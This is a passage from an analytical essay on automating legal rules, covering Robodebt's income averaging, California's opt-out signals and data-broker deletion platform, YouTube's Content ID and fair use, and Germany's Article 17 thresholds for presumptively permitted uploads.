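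The scheme also changed who had to find the missing facts. Previously, when the records did not match, staff would often investigate and could get the details from the employer. Under Robodebt, the department left this to the recipients, some of whom had to track down payslips from several years earlier, perhaps from a business that had since closed. If they failed, or never saw the letter, the department used the average. The law required the government to establish a debt before demanding repayment, but in practice the scheme made people prove that they owed nothing. Removing the investigation also made the scheme cheap enough to expand from roughly 20,000 reviews a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

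Some people challenged their debts successfully, but this did little for anyone else. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the government did not appeal, though an appeal might have produced a binding precedent. The department continued to use averages. Only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, did the government concede that a demand based on averaged income was not valid. The court declared this with the consent of both sides.

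A class action followed. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved its settlement in June 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. He called the episode a "shameful chapter". The government had already promised refunds, and the settlement added $112 million in compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million.

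A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet did not mention averaging or any need to change the law. The commission also heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

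Computers can apply an income test. A simple spreadsheet could have calculated every one of these payments correctly from fortnightly earnings, but the department didn't have those figures, so it guessed them and treated people's silence as confirmation. In December 2020 Australia changed both the data and the rule. Recipients now report their pay when they receive it instead of when they earn it, and the system can fill in many of the figures from reports that employers send to the tax office each payday, so it usually has the number the law requires.

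### A request that a browser can send

California has gone further in writing law that software can apply. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents tell a business to stop selling their personal information, or sharing it for advertising based on their activity across different websites. They don't have to give a reason, and the business can't refuse by arguing that its own interest in the sale is stronger. The GDPR's legitimate interests test requires someone to weigh the competing interests in each case, whereas California's lawmakers weighed them once for everyone and made the answer depend on whether the person has asked.

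Global Privacy Control, which a group of privacy researchers, browser makers and publishers introduced in 2020, lets people automatically ask websites not to sell or share their personal information. When the setting is on, the browser adds a short line, "Sec-GPC: 1", to its requests for web pages. The site only has to check for the 1. An older signal called Do Not Track worked nearly the same way, but most websites ignored it because no law required them to honor it. California's regulations require businesses that sell or share personal information to treat a signal like Global Privacy Control as a valid opt-out for that browser or device, and also for the person if the business knows who they are.

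Kaplow's argument about frequency applies especially strongly here, since one browser may send the same opt-out signal thousands of times a week. Companies have still mishandled these signals. In August 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million after California's attorney general alleged that its website ignored the signal. Healthline, a health information site, agreed to pay $1.55 million in July 2025. The attorney general's office said that after the office opted out, the site kept sending data to advertisers, including the titles of articles that could suggest a reader had a particular disease.

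California's privacy agency has brought similar cases. It fined the clothing company Todd Snyder about $345,000 in May 2025, after a badly configured privacy tool stopped people from opting out for 40 days. The company had relied on an outside supplier for the tool, but the agency did not accept that as an excuse. In September 2025 the agency fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million, partly for failing to honour opt-out signals.

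In most of these cases, the difficulty was getting dozens of trackers to follow a clear instruction. Such failures are easy to catch from outside the company, because an investigator can switch on the opt-out signal, load a page and watch where the data goes, without knowing who the visitor is or what the company was thinking. Nobody could check a company's balancing of legitimate interests this way. In September 2025, California, Colorado and Connecticut announced a joint search for companies that ignored the signal.

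The Sephora case did involve a legal judgment, though. Sephora had let other companies put trackers on its site in return for analytics and advertising services. The attorney general could call this a sale because the statute covers exchanges for money "or other valuable consideration". But a transfer to a supplier is not a sale if a suitable contract limits what the supplier may do with the data. The browser signal can't show whether a tracker involves a sale, so someone has to read the contract, but only once for each tracker, and the answer then applies to every visitor.

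The signal also identifies a browser, not necessarily a person. If a woman turns it on in her browser at home and later opens the same company's app on her television, the company has to connect the two. In February 2026 Disney agreed to pay $2.75 million to settle allegations that it had applied some opt-outs only to the device or streaming service they came from, even when customers were logged in to accounts that linked their devices and services.

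It can also be unclear whether the 1 expresses anybody's choice, because some browsers advertised as protecting privacy send it by default. Colorado also requires companies to obey the signal. Under its rules, choosing a browser known for its privacy features can count as a choice, but a default setting in software that came with the device does not. The signal may also conflict with a loyalty scheme that a person has joined and that depends on selling her data. California lets the business tell her about the conflict and ask what she wants, just as a chatbot can ask what a song lyric is for. From January 2027, a law passed in 2025 will require browser makers to offer Californians a setting that sends an opt-out signal.

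### One deletion request for every data broker

California's Delete Act of 2023 applies the same idea to data brokers, companies that sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. More than 500 have registered with the state, and people who wanted all of them to delete their data used to have to write to each one. Since January 2026, residents have been able to file a single request through the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). The state's privacy agency runs DROP and verifies that the person lives in California, so brokers don't have to ask for proof of residency.

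Since 1 August 2026 the brokers have had to collect the requests at least once every 45 days and delete the data of everyone they can match. To avoid giving them new personal information, the platform supplies hashes, codes computed from details such as an email address or phone number. A broker computes codes from its own records in the same way and looks for matches. A single capital letter would change the code completely, so the regulations prescribe how to standardize each detail before hashing it.

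A match can still be ambiguous, for example when a family shares a phone number. If a detail matches several people in a broker's files, the broker has to stop selling data about all of them but doesn't have to delete that data. This is sensible because an opt-out is much easier to reverse than a deletion.

The penalty for ignoring deletion requests is $200 per request per day, so a broker that failed to act on 1,000 requests for 30 days would owe $6 million. But the system only reaches brokers that register, and the agency's early fines under the Act were for failing to register. In January 2026, for instance, the financial data company S&P Global agreed to pay $62,600, or $200 for each of the 313 days it had been unregistered. The company blamed an administrative error.

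A plain opt-out rule may work better than a balancing test for a woman hiding from a violent former partner, because she can have her address removed from data brokers' files without telling anyone why she is afraid. A lawyer who needs an address to serve court papers also loses those files as a source, however good his reasons, because the broker does not weigh them.

Most of the Act's exceptions depend on facts that are not available to the platform. A broker may keep information it needs for certain purposes, such as complying with a legal obligation or preventing fraud. Credit reports covered by a separate federal law are exempt, and so is much of the information in public records, which can include a homeowner's address. Each broker initially decides for itself whether an exception applies. From 2028 the Act will require brokers to have an independent auditor check their compliance every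 three years.

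## YouTube's Content ID and fair use

California's opt-out signal works because the only legal question is whether a person has opted out. Whether someone may post a video with another person's song in it depends on much more. YouTube's Content ID system, which dates from 2007, makes more than two billion copyright claims a year by matching uploads to copyrighted works, and it accounts for over 99 percent of copyright actions on the site. It is very good at recognizing copies, but YouTube did not design it to tell whether a copy is fair use.

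### From reference file to formal notice

A rightsholder gives YouTube a reference file, such as the recording of a song, along with the owner's name and the countries where the owner holds the rights. YouTube turns the file into a fingerprint, a compact digital description of its sound or pictures, and looks for the same fingerprint in users' uploads. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026) explains that for music, the system first looks for the same recording and, if it finds none, looks for the same melody, which lets it catch cover versions.

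When Content ID finds a match, it claims the video and takes the action the rightsholder chose in advance. Blocking stops people from watching the video, sometimes only in certain countries. Monetizing puts adverts on it and gives the rightsholder a share of the revenue. Tracking only collects viewing statistics. Rightsholders monetized over 90 percent of claims in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, so most claimed videos stay up.

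An uploader who thinks a claim is wrong can contest it in stages:

1. Dispute: the rightsholder has 30 days to release the claim or reinstate it. If the rightsholder does nothing, the claim lapses.
2. Appeal: if the rightsholder reinstates the claim, the uploader can appeal. The rightsholder then has seven days to release the claim or send YouTube a formal removal request.
3. Formal notice: if the request is valid, YouTube removes the video and gives the channel a copyright strike. A channel that collects too many strikes can lose its account.
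4. Counter-notification: the uploader can formally ask for the video back. YouTube restores it unless the rightsholder shows within 10 business days that it has gone to court.

The rightsholder, not YouTube, decides both the dispute and the appeal. YouTube defends this by saying that it is not a court and cannot determine who owns a work or whether an uploader has a licence. It does check that each counter-notification is complete and explains the uploader's right to use the material. In the second half of 2023, it declined to forward about 76 percent of counter-notifications.

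YouTube also limits who can submit reference files, because one bad file can generate thousands of wrong claims. In YouTube's example, a news channel submitted NASA's public domain footage of a Mars rover, and Content ID then made claims against everyone else who had used the footage, including NASA. In 2025 only 7,626 rightsholders had access to the system, and 4,454 of them used it.

### What a match reveals about fair use

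A match identifies the work and shows how many seconds of it appear and how much of the video they fill. Of the four fair use factors, this bears most directly on the amount used. The type of work may also help in assessing its nature, since a pop song is usually more creative than a news report. But a match doesn't show why the work was copied, and it only occasionally helps show the effect on the market. A video that plays a whole song over a picture of the album cover could clearly replace a paid stream. The length of a 20-second clip alone doesn't show whether anyone would watch the video instead of paying for the song.

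Rightsholders can set Content ID to treat short and long clips differently. In an early company blog post, *Content ID and Fair Use*, YouTube product manager Shenaz Zack gave the example of a record label that blocks videos with more than a minute of a song and leaves up those with less. Zack called length a "proxy" for context, which Content ID could not identify. The system might treat a video of a baby dancing to a minute of a pop song the same as a university lecture on copyright that uses the same minute, even though only one might be fair use.

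Those two videos look and sound very different, so the uploads contain the relevant facts, but Content ID doesn't use them. A filter that used a current AI model could easily tell a lecture from a dancing baby, but it couldn't tell whether the lecturer had a licence. As late as 2024, YouTube told users on a help page that systems like Content ID "can't decide fair use" because only courts can, though it has since removed that sentence.

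### What *Lenz* requires, and when

US law requires rightsholders to consider fair use, but apparently only when they send a formal notice. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a site can avoid liability for its users' uploads if, among other things, it promptly removes material after a proper notice. The notice must state that the sender believes in good faith that neither the copyright owner nor the law has authorized the use. The Ninth Circuit held in *Lenz v. Universal Music* (the dancing baby case, as amended in 2016) that the law authorizes fair use, so a sender must consider it before sending a notice.

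An assistant in Universal's legal department searched YouTube for Prince songs and picked out videos in which a song was recognizable and the focus. His guidelines did not mention fair use. He included Stephanie Lenz's video in a notice listing more than 200 videos. YouTube took her video down in June 2007 and restored it in mid-July, after Lenz found lawyers willing to work for free and sent a second counter-notification.

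The duty is fairly light. A sender needs only an honest belief that the use is not fair, and the court said it could not dispute such a belief even if it would have concluded otherwise. But a sender who never considers fair use, or only pretends to, can owe damages. Two of the judges left it to a jury to decide whether Universal had done enough, while the third would have ruled for Lenz immediately because the company admitted that it had not considered fair use as such. The parties settled in 2018, before a jury could decide.

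The Ninth Circuit's original opinion in *Lenz v. Universal Music Corp* (2015) suggested that it might be enough to use a program that flagged a video only if its pictures and sound both matched the same work and that work made up nearly all of the video. People could then review the remaining videos. The court later withdrew this example along with the rest of its passage on algorithms. The example came from a brief by groups supporting Lenz, whose own video would not have been flagged because she had filmed the pictures herself.

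This would be a sensible use of matching because it relies on the machine only where a match is most informative about fair use. Someone who uploads a whole film unaltered will rarely have a good defence. The court withdrew this passage along with a remark that considering fair use "need not be searching or intensive". *Ninth Circuit Issues Amended Opinion in Dancing Baby DMCA Notice and Takedown*, a note from the law firm Fish & Richardson, puts the cuts at nearly two pages. The judges did not replace the passage with a rule against algorithms, so they have neither approved nor prohibited rightsholders' use of them.

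The duty probably does not extend to ordinary Content ID claims. It comes from a statement that the DMCA requires in a takedown notice, and a Content ID claim is a private arrangement between YouTube and the rightsholder. YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims* distinguishes claims from removal requests, and on its fair use page YouTube mentions the duty only in connection with removal requests. The *Lenz* opinion does not discuss Content ID claims. If so, a record label can collect the advertising revenue from a critic's video for years, and *Lenz* does not require it to consider whether the video is fair use.

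Few Content ID claims lead to a formal removal request through the appeals process. In the second half of 2023, Content ID made about 1.016 billion claims, and rightsholders answered roughly 82,000 appeals with a formal removal request, or one for every 12,400 claims. This figure excludes removal requests sent outside the appeals process, which rightsholders can make at any time. YouTube sometimes asks senders to confirm that they have considered exceptions such as fair use, and it refuses the request if they don't answer adequately. In the same six months, it refused requests for this reason for 0.42 percent of the videos that people tried to remove through its public web form.

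### The dispute figures for 2024 and 2025

YouTube publishes figures on how often uploaders contest claims and how those disputes end. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* gives the numbers for that year, and a later article on the site covers 2025. The last two rows of this table can be calculated from the others.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | about 2.2 billion | 2.503 billion |
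| Share disputed | 0.54% of automated claims | 0.51% of all claims |
| Disputes resolved for the uploader | over 65% | 67.4% |
| Claims reversed after a dispute | about 7.7 million | about 8.7 million |
| Reversals as a share of claims | about 0.35% | about 0.35% |

Applying the 0.54 percent dispute rate to the 2.2 billion claims in 2024 gives 11.9 million disputes, and a 65 percent reversal rate gives 7.7 million reversals. This treats every claim as automated, which makes little difference because rightsholders made only 0.31 percent of claims by hand. The 65 percent is a rounded minimum. TorrentFreak later put the 2024 rate at 70 percent, which would mean 8.3 million reversals, or 0.38 percent of claims.

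The error rate is 0.35 percent only if every undisputed claim was correct. There were 2.49 billion undisputed claims in 2025, so even a small error rate among them would mean more wrong claims than appear in the dispute figures. The next table shows the overall error rate under different assumptions about the undisputed claims, counting every reversed claim as wrong and every claim that survived a dispute as right.

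| Assumed error rate among undisputed claims | Wrong claims in 2025 | Overall error rate | Share of wrong claims reversed by disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.7 million | 0.35% | 100% |
| 1% | 34 million | 1.3% | 26% |
| 5% | 133 million | 5.3% | 7% |
| 10% | 258 million | 10.3% | 3% |

All four rows fit YouTube's published figures equally well.

The success rate of 65 or 67 percent covers only disputed claims. People who dispute a claim probably have better reasons than those who don't, so the rate is a poor guide to the claims nobody disputed. It may not even measure how many disputed claims were wrong, because YouTube counts a dispute as successful when the rightsholder fails to answer in time. Arnórsson and colleagues cite a study by Berkowitz in which rightsholders released 8 of 29 disputed claims and let the other 21 expire. If that split held for all of 2025, rightsholders would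 have conceded only about 2.4 million claims, less than 0.1 percent of all claims. But 29 claims are far too few to support that estimate, and a company may also ignore a dispute because it knows that its claim is weak.

The failed disputes don't prove that the claim was right either, since the rightsholder decides the dispute itself. In late 2023, uploaders gave up after 94 percent of failed disputes. But uploaders who appealed in 2025 won 75 percent of the time. On appeal, a rightsholder can no longer just reinstate its claim and has to either send a formal notice or let the claim go. Some of the rightsholders who lost may have decided that they could not honestly sign the notice, and others that the video was not worth the trouble.

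### Audits of notices and claims

Because the dispute figures miss so much, researchers have checked samples of takedown notices. For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield manually examined a random sample of 1,826 requests from more than 108 million, most of them automated requests to Google's web search. In 4.2 percent, the targeted material clearly did not match the work that the sender said it was protecting. About 28 percent raised questions about their validity, a broader category that included possible fair use and poorly identified material.

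These percentages are more informative than a dispute rate because the researchers checked requests that nobody had contested. But they don't carry over to Content ID, because senders often found web pages by searching for words in a title, which is much cruder than Content ID's fingerprint matching. A questionable notice may also turn out to be valid.

For *Playing with machines* (2020), Joanne Gray and Nicolas Suzor collected data on 76.7 million YouTube videos, trained a language model to sort them into categories that often give rise to copyright disputes, and compared how often videos in each category were removed because of Content ID or a DMCA notice. The comparison shows where removals are concentrated, but not how many were mistakes. It also misses most of what Content ID does, since a monetized video stays online.

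In a preliminary paper from July 2026, Arnórsson and colleagues avoided these problems by uploading music whose copyright status they already knew. They posted private, blank videos with a soundtrack and waited for claims. One set contained 4,000 excerpts from copyrighted recordings, all of which a perfect system would claim. Another contained 790 recordings of old classical pieces that Content ID should never claim, because the compositions were out of copyright and the performers had released the recordings under licences that YouTube's rules exclude from the system.

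| | Copyrighted recordings | Free classical recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads | 4,000 | 790 |
| Claimed | 2,186 (54.7%) | 359 (45.4%) |
| Not claimed | 1,814 (45.3%) | 431 (54.6%) |

When Content ID claimed one of the copyrighted recordings, it identified the right work 97.9 percent of the time, so the matching itself worked very well. It probably missed so many of the others because their owners had not supplied reference files or had chosen not to enforce their rights. A track of average popularity had about a 90 percent chance of being claimed if it came from a major label and about a 58 percent chance if it came from an independent one.

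With the classical music, the system usually recognized the composition but always attributed the performance to another recording. Some claims also rested on false information from rightsholders. One piece by Joseph Haydn, who died in 1809, appeared in the database as the work of Béla Bartók, who died in 1945. The researchers found a similar problem with works that were still under copyright in Europe but had entered the public domain in the United States. About 49 percent of the claims on these works applied in the United States anyway. A rule, not a standard, determines when a copyright expires, but YouTube does not require rightsholders to enter an expiry date. As with Robodebt, the computer could have applied the rule with the right data.

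Content ID can have a false claim rate of 45 percent for a small group of lawful users and a reversal rate of only 0.35 percent because the two figures have different denominators. If people upload 10,000 videos with copyrighted pop songs and 100 with free classical recordings, and Content ID claims each kind at the rate in the table, it makes 5,465 correct claims and 45 wrong ones. Less than 1 percent of its claims are then wrong, but almost half of the people who uploaded free classical music have received a false claim.

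The audit did not test fair use. The researchers checked whether anyone could validly claim the music, and their blank videos contained no commentary, parody or other material for a court to consider. Their results show that Content ID makes many mistakes on questions that need no legal judgment. A claim that was correct in their test could be a false refusal if a critic had used the same 30 seconds of music in a review.

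### The argument over low dispute rates

YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* (2021) introduced the company's first copyright transparency report and pointed to "low levels of disputes relative to total claims", particularly for automatic detection. In its report on late 2022, YouTube said uploaders were about twice as likely to dispute a rightsholder's manual claim as an automated one, and credited the difference to years of tuning its tools. YouTube also argues that the high success rate of disputes shows uploaders have "real recourse" when a claim is wrong.

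Some rightsholders think the risk to fair use is exaggerated and that YouTube should give more rightsholders access to its tools. Creative First, a site that campaigns for the film industry, rejects the prediction that wider access would lead to mass claims on fair uses, under the heading "The Myth of Fair Use Abuse". The audit partly supports independent labels' case for access, since Content ID missed so many of their recordings. But the false claims on classical music suggest that YouTube would also have to check reference files more carefully if it let more people submit them.

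The low dispute rate is some evidence that Content ID's automated claims are usually valid. YouTube notifies uploaders of claims and lets them dispute online. If a tenth of all claims were obviously wrong, one might expect uploaders to dispute more than one in 200, especially those who make videos for a living. The higher dispute rate for manual claims is weaker evidence. Rightsholders make manual claims on videos that the software missed, sometimes because the clip was very short, and a very short clip is more likely to be fair use. Uploaders may dispute manual claims more often because these cases are harder, regardless of how accurate the automated claims are.

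Critics reply that uploaders are afraid to object. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group whose lawyers represented Lenz, says creators worry that a dispute will lead to a formal notice, then a strike and eventually the loss of their channel. Many can't find an audience as large as YouTube's anywhere else. One music reviewer told the group that he accepts every claim, and loses most or all of the direct income from his videos, because disputing them would take months. Geddes (2020), in *Meet Your New Overlords*, also reads the low dispute rate as evidence of a chilling effect.

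YouTube's warnings could add to this fear. YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim* advises people to dispute only if they are confident they have all the necessary rights, and warns of penalties for repeated or malicious abuse. Someone relying on fair use can rarely be that confident, since even judges disagree about it. Disputing a claim is less risky than many creators seem to think, because rightsholders very rarely respond with a formal notice. After an appeal, they can also delay a removal by seven days, which gives the uploader time to withdraw the appeal and avoid a strike.

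The later stages fit the critics' account better. In the second half of 2023, when a rightsholder answered an appeal with a formal removal request, the uploader cancelled the appeal or deleted the video 84 percent of the time. YouTube removed the remaining 13,486 videos, and uploaders sent counter-notifications for only 2,996 of them. Fewer than 1 percent of counter-notifications led to a lawsuit, which would be fewer than 30 cases out of a billion claims. Some of these uploaders no doubt realized that they were in the wrong, but the figures don't show how many were in the right and afraid of a strike.

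Many others may not care. Lenz earned no advertising money from her video. If Universal had monetized it through Content ID instead of having it removed, she might have noticed some adverts and done nothing, whether or not her use was fair. People object much more often when they lose the video. In 2025, uploaders contested 9.9 percent of removals that came through the public web form, about 19 times the rate for Content ID claims. But the web form also attracts more abuse. YouTube judged over 6 percent of its requests to be likely false claims of ownership, so the loss of the video may explain only part of the gap.

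YouTube could largely settle the argument by having independent lawyers review a random sample of undisputed claims. If the true error rate were 1 percent, a sample of 2,000 claims would give an estimate between roughly 0.6 and 1.5 percent, which is precise enough to rule out most of the assumed error rates in the table. The lawyers would need to watch each video and, in doubtful cases, ask the uploader about its purpose and any licence. Content ID makes its claims without the uploader's answers to these questions.

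## Europe's upload filters and Germany's numerical thresholds

In Germany, a platform must ask the uploader whether the use is lawful before automatically blocking an upload, unless the borrowed excerpt is very short. The legislature, rather than a company's engineers, set the limits for "very short" in seconds, characters and kilobytes. The German law implements Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive. A directive sets a result that each member state must achieve through its own legislation.

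### What Article 17 requires

While the DMCA lets a platform wait for a notice, Article 17, headed *Use of protected content by online content-sharing service providers*, makes the platform responsible from the start. A site that shows users' uploads to the public counts as using the works itself, so it needs the rightsholders' permission. Without permission, it is liable for infringing uploads unless it can show that it:

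1. made its best efforts to get permission;
2. made its best efforts to keep specific works off the site, once the rightsholders had supplied the necessary information about them; and
3. acted quickly on well-founded notices and made its best efforts to stop the same works from coming back.

"Best efforts" is a standard, and what it requires depends on factors such as the size of the service and the cost of suitable tools. Services less than three years old with a turnover below €10 million have lighter duties.

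Under the same article, blocking must not keep lawful uploads off the site, and every member state must let users rely on exceptions for quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche. Users must also be able to complain, and a person must be available to review decisions to block or remove their uploads.

Without strong safeguards, a platform has a financial reason to block too much. If it expects to lose €500 for each infringing clip it lets through but only €5 for each lawful clip it blocks, it saves money by blocking a clip unless it is about 99 percent sure the clip is lawful, as in the home address example.

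### Poland's challenge

Poland asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) to annul these blocking duties, arguing that they violated freedom of expression. It said that Article 17 gave platforms no clear rules for filtering, and that a lawful post could lose all its interest before anyone unblocked it. In April 2022 the court dismissed the case, *Poland v Parliament and Council*, but accepted much of Poland's argument about filters.

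The CJEU agreed that platforms with many uploads would in practice have to use automatic filters. At the hearing, neither the EU institutions nor the governments supporting them could name an alternative. The court also agreed that filtering uploads before publication restricts free expression and that the EU legislature was responsible for the restriction. It upheld Article 17 only because of the safeguards that come with the blocking duty.

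The difference in wording between the two duties was important. A platform must make its best efforts to block infringing works, but it must succeed in leaving lawful uploads available. The court repeated its earlier view that a filter is incompatible with free expression if it "might not distinguish adequately between unlawful content and lawful content" and could therefore block lawful communications.

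The court did not set a numerical threshold for "adequately". It evidently expected some mistakes, because it also relied on the complaints procedure, which exists to correct wrongful blocking. Read literally, however, the ban on blocking lawful uploads would rule out a filter that wrongly blocked 1 percent of them, or 10,000 in every million.

The law also cannot require a platform to block an upload if the platform would have to assess independently whether it is unlawful, according to the CJEU's press release on the case, *Judgment in Case C-401/19 Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022). An unaltered copy of a whole film needs little assessment, but a film clip inside a review may need a lot. For the clip, the rightsholder may have to send a notice with enough information for the platform to see the infringement without a detailed legal examination. The US court in *Lenz* suggested a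 similar division of labour in the passage it later withdrew.

### The German test for a presumptively permitted use

Germany turned this division into a set of conditions that software can mostly check. Its 2021 law on the copyright liability of online platforms, the *Urheberrechts-Diensteanbieter-Gesetz*, creates a category of "presumptively permitted" uses, which a platform generally has to leave online until a complaint about them is decided. In its bill, published by the Bundestag, the government stated that the aim was to prevent disproportionate blocking by automated systems.

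Under the act as passed in 2021, a user's upload qualifies if it meets three conditions:

1. It contains less than half of the other person's work.
2. It combines the excerpt with other content.
3. The excerpt is a minor use, or the user has flagged it as legally permitted.

A minor use has to be non-commercial or earn only insignificant revenue, and it has to stay within these limits:

| Material | Limit for a minor use |
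|---|---|
| Film or video | 15 seconds per work |
| Audio | 15 seconds per track |
| Text | 160 characters per text |
| Photograph or graphic | 125 kilobytes per image |

A 12-second clip from a 20-second advert is under the 15-second limit but does not qualify, because it uses more than half of the work. The half-of-the-work condition does not apply to images, since people usually need to show the whole picture. The limit in kilobytes is only a rough proxy for how much someone has taken, because the same photograph can take up 100 kilobytes or several megabytes depending on its resolution and compression.

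Fingerprint matching can supply most of these measurements, including the share of the work used if the reference file is complete. But it can't show whether the uploader is making money, and "insignificant revenue" has no numerical threshold, so even this test requires some judgment.

If the excerpt is over the limit and the filter is about to block it during upload, the platform has to tell the user that the rightsholder wants it blocked, explain that the user needs a legal exception, and let the user flag the upload as covered by one. If the filter catches the excerpt only after publication, the upload counts as presumptively permitted for 48 hours even without a flag, which gives the user time to respond.

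The platform then informs the rightsholder, who can complain but must give reasons. The platform must hear both sides and decide within a week of the complaint. An impartial human must make the decision, whereas in the first two stages of a Content ID dispute the rightsholder judges its own claim. Either side can still go to court afterwards.

The act makes two exceptions for urgent cases. During a first broadcast, such as a live football match, the rightsholder can ask for automatic blocking without these protections, so even a ten-second clip of a goal may be blocked. A "trusted" rightsholder can also have any presumptively permitted upload blocked while the complaint is pending. A person working for the rightsholder must first check the upload, and the rightsholder must declare that the presumption is wrong and that leaving the upload online would seriously damage the work's commercial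 value.

### Two clips under the German test

Suppose a studio has asked a platform to block a 100-minute film. A student uploads 40 seconds of its courtroom scene, dubbed with new dialogue that mocks the hero and intercut with shots of herself as the judge. Her video is a lawful parody. A man ends his holiday video with 12 seconds of the film's final scene because he likes it. No exception covers him, because he adds no comment and nothing in his video relates to the film. Neither earns anything from the upload.

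| | Parody, 40 seconds | Holiday video, 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Less than half of the film? | Yes | Yes |
| Combined with other content? | Yes | Yes |
| Within the 15-second limit? | No | Yes |
| Does the user have to flag it? | Yes | No |
| Status while a complaint is pending | Online, if flagged | Online |
| Correct decision by the reviewer | Lawful, stays online | Unlawful, comes down |

If the filter had treated 15 seconds as the limit of lawful use, it would have misjudged both clips. The numerical limits determine only whether a clip stays online during a dispute and whether the user has to do anything to keep it there. *De minimis uses and the German implementation of Art 17 DSM Directive*, a guest post on the copyright blog IPKat, likewise says that the section containing the limits has no direct effect on whether a use is lawful.

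The process can still block a lawful upload or leave an infringing one online. If the student ignores the warning, the filter blocks her parody and she has to complain to get it back. If the studio is a trusted rightsholder and wrongly objects, her parody could be offline for up to a week. The man's clip stays up indefinitely if the studio never complains.

The student also takes a greater legal risk. Until the complaint is decided, the act protects users from copyright liability only for minor uses, so she could be liable for that period if her clip turned out not to be a parody. Users who repeatedly flag uploads wrongly also lose the ability to flag for a while. The man doesn't have to make any legal judgment about his 12 seconds, and he is not liable while they remain presumptively permitted.

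The platform's incentives change too. It is not liable for a presumptively permitted upload while the complaint is pending, and afterwards it owes damages only if it was at fault in handling the complaint. It must still pay authors reasonable remuneration for these uses through a collecting society. In the earlier example, the expected €500 loss from leaving an infringing clip online would mostly disappear, and so would the main reason for blocking a doubtful one.

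Whether an upload stays online by default can matter long after the one-week deadline because many people never complain. The figures below are invented and based on the assumptions that 10 percent of users complain when a platform blocks a lawful clip, that rightsholders complain about 70 percent of unlawful clips and no lawful ones, and that reviewers make no mistakes.

| 1,000 matched clips | If the platform blocks first: lawful clips that stay blocked | If it publishes first: unlawful clips that stay online |
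|---|---|---|
| 600 lawful, 400 unlawful | 540 | 120 |
| 100 lawful, 900 unlawful | 90 | 270 |

Publishing first causes fewer lasting errors in the top row and more in the bottom row. The German thresholds therefore make the most sense if short excerpts combined with other material are usually lawful, or do little harm when they are unlawful.

### What counts as pastiche

The human reviewer has to apply the exceptions, and pastiche was the least settled of them until the CJEU ruled on it in April 2026. The case, known as *Pelham II*, arose because the producers of the 1997 song "Nur mir" had copied about two seconds of rhythm from "Metall auf Metall", a 1977 track by the German band Kraftwerk, and looped it without permission. The two sides had litigated for more than 20 years.

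According to the CJEU's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for ‘pastiche’* (2026), a pastiche must evoke an existing work while being noticeably different from it. It must also use some of the work's characteristic elements to engage in a recognizable artistic or creative dialogue with it. The dialogue can be an open imitation of style, a tribute, or humorous or critical engagement. The exception does not cover concealed imitation, and the court rejected treating it as a catch-all for creative uses of protected material.

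It is enough that a person who knows the original could recognize the pastiche; nobody has to prove what the creator intended. This makes the test somewhat easier to automate than fair use, because much of the evidence is in the two works themselves. A system could compare them without asking about the uploader's plans or waiting to see how sales change. But it would still have to judge whether the upload engages with the original or merely contains it.

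By this test, the man's holiday video is probably not a pastiche, since it evokes the film without engaging with it. The student's clip might be one, even if a reviewer did not find it funny enough to be a parody. The court left the Kraftwerk dispute itself to the German Federal Court of Justice, so *All you need is dialogue*, a Wolters Kluwer commentary, calls the ruling only "partial closure".

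The sample was far below Germany's 15-second limit, yet courts considered its legality for two decades. If someone uploaded "Nur mir" commercially today, it would not count as a minor use, and the uploader would have to flag it.

### Objections from rightsholders and users

Before parliament adopted the German limits, Rammstein, Peter Maffay, Die Toten Hosen and more than 1,200 other musicians signed an open letter against a rule for minor uses, according to the IPKat post. Their opposition is reasonable, because fifteen seconds can include a song's best-known line and, on some apps, is long enough for a whole video. The limits also require rightsholders to check notifications and write complaints, which is easier for a large studio than for a photographer working alone. The act's payment rule compensates authors for some of this but does not give them back control over where their work appears.

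Rightsholders had more reason to like the ruling on Article 17 itself. In its *Statement on CJEU Ruling in Case C-401/19* (2022), EVA, which represents visual artists' interests, welcomed the dismissal of Poland's case. A win for Poland would have removed platforms' duty to prevent infringing works from appearing.

Users' groups drew a different lesson from the same judgment. The EFF emphasized that a filter fails EU law if it cannot separate lawful from unlawful uploads. On that reading, a platform cannot lawfully rely on matching alone to block excerpts, since a parody and a pirated copy can produce similar matches. The German act deals with this by letting users claim that their upload is lawful, but they have to notice the warning and understand what a quotation or a parody is. The act also gives no presumption of lawful use to someone who quotes an entire short poem to analyze it, even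 if the quotation is lawful.

The CJEU reviewed the directive and expressly declined to rule on national laws, so its judgment did not settle whether Germany's solution is valid. The court did tell member states to strike a fair balance between the rights involved.

National differences also cause trouble for filters. *The Post-DSM Copyright Report* (2026), by COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for users' rights in copyright, covers how all the member states implemented the directive. At a public discussion of the findings, COMMUNIA (2026) reported that several states protect parody, caricature and pastiche only on content-sharing platforms. In those states, a video that is lawful on a platform might be unlawful on its maker's own website, and a filter trained on decisions about one setting would make mistakes in the other.

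### Evidence on overblocking and the Commission's review

Little is known so far about how much lawful material Europe's filters block. A European Commission staff document examines the lighter rules for small and new services but leaves an overall assessment of Article 17 to a later review. The Content ID audit does not show how much lawful material is blocked either, because it counted claims rather than blocked uploads and did not test parody or quotation.

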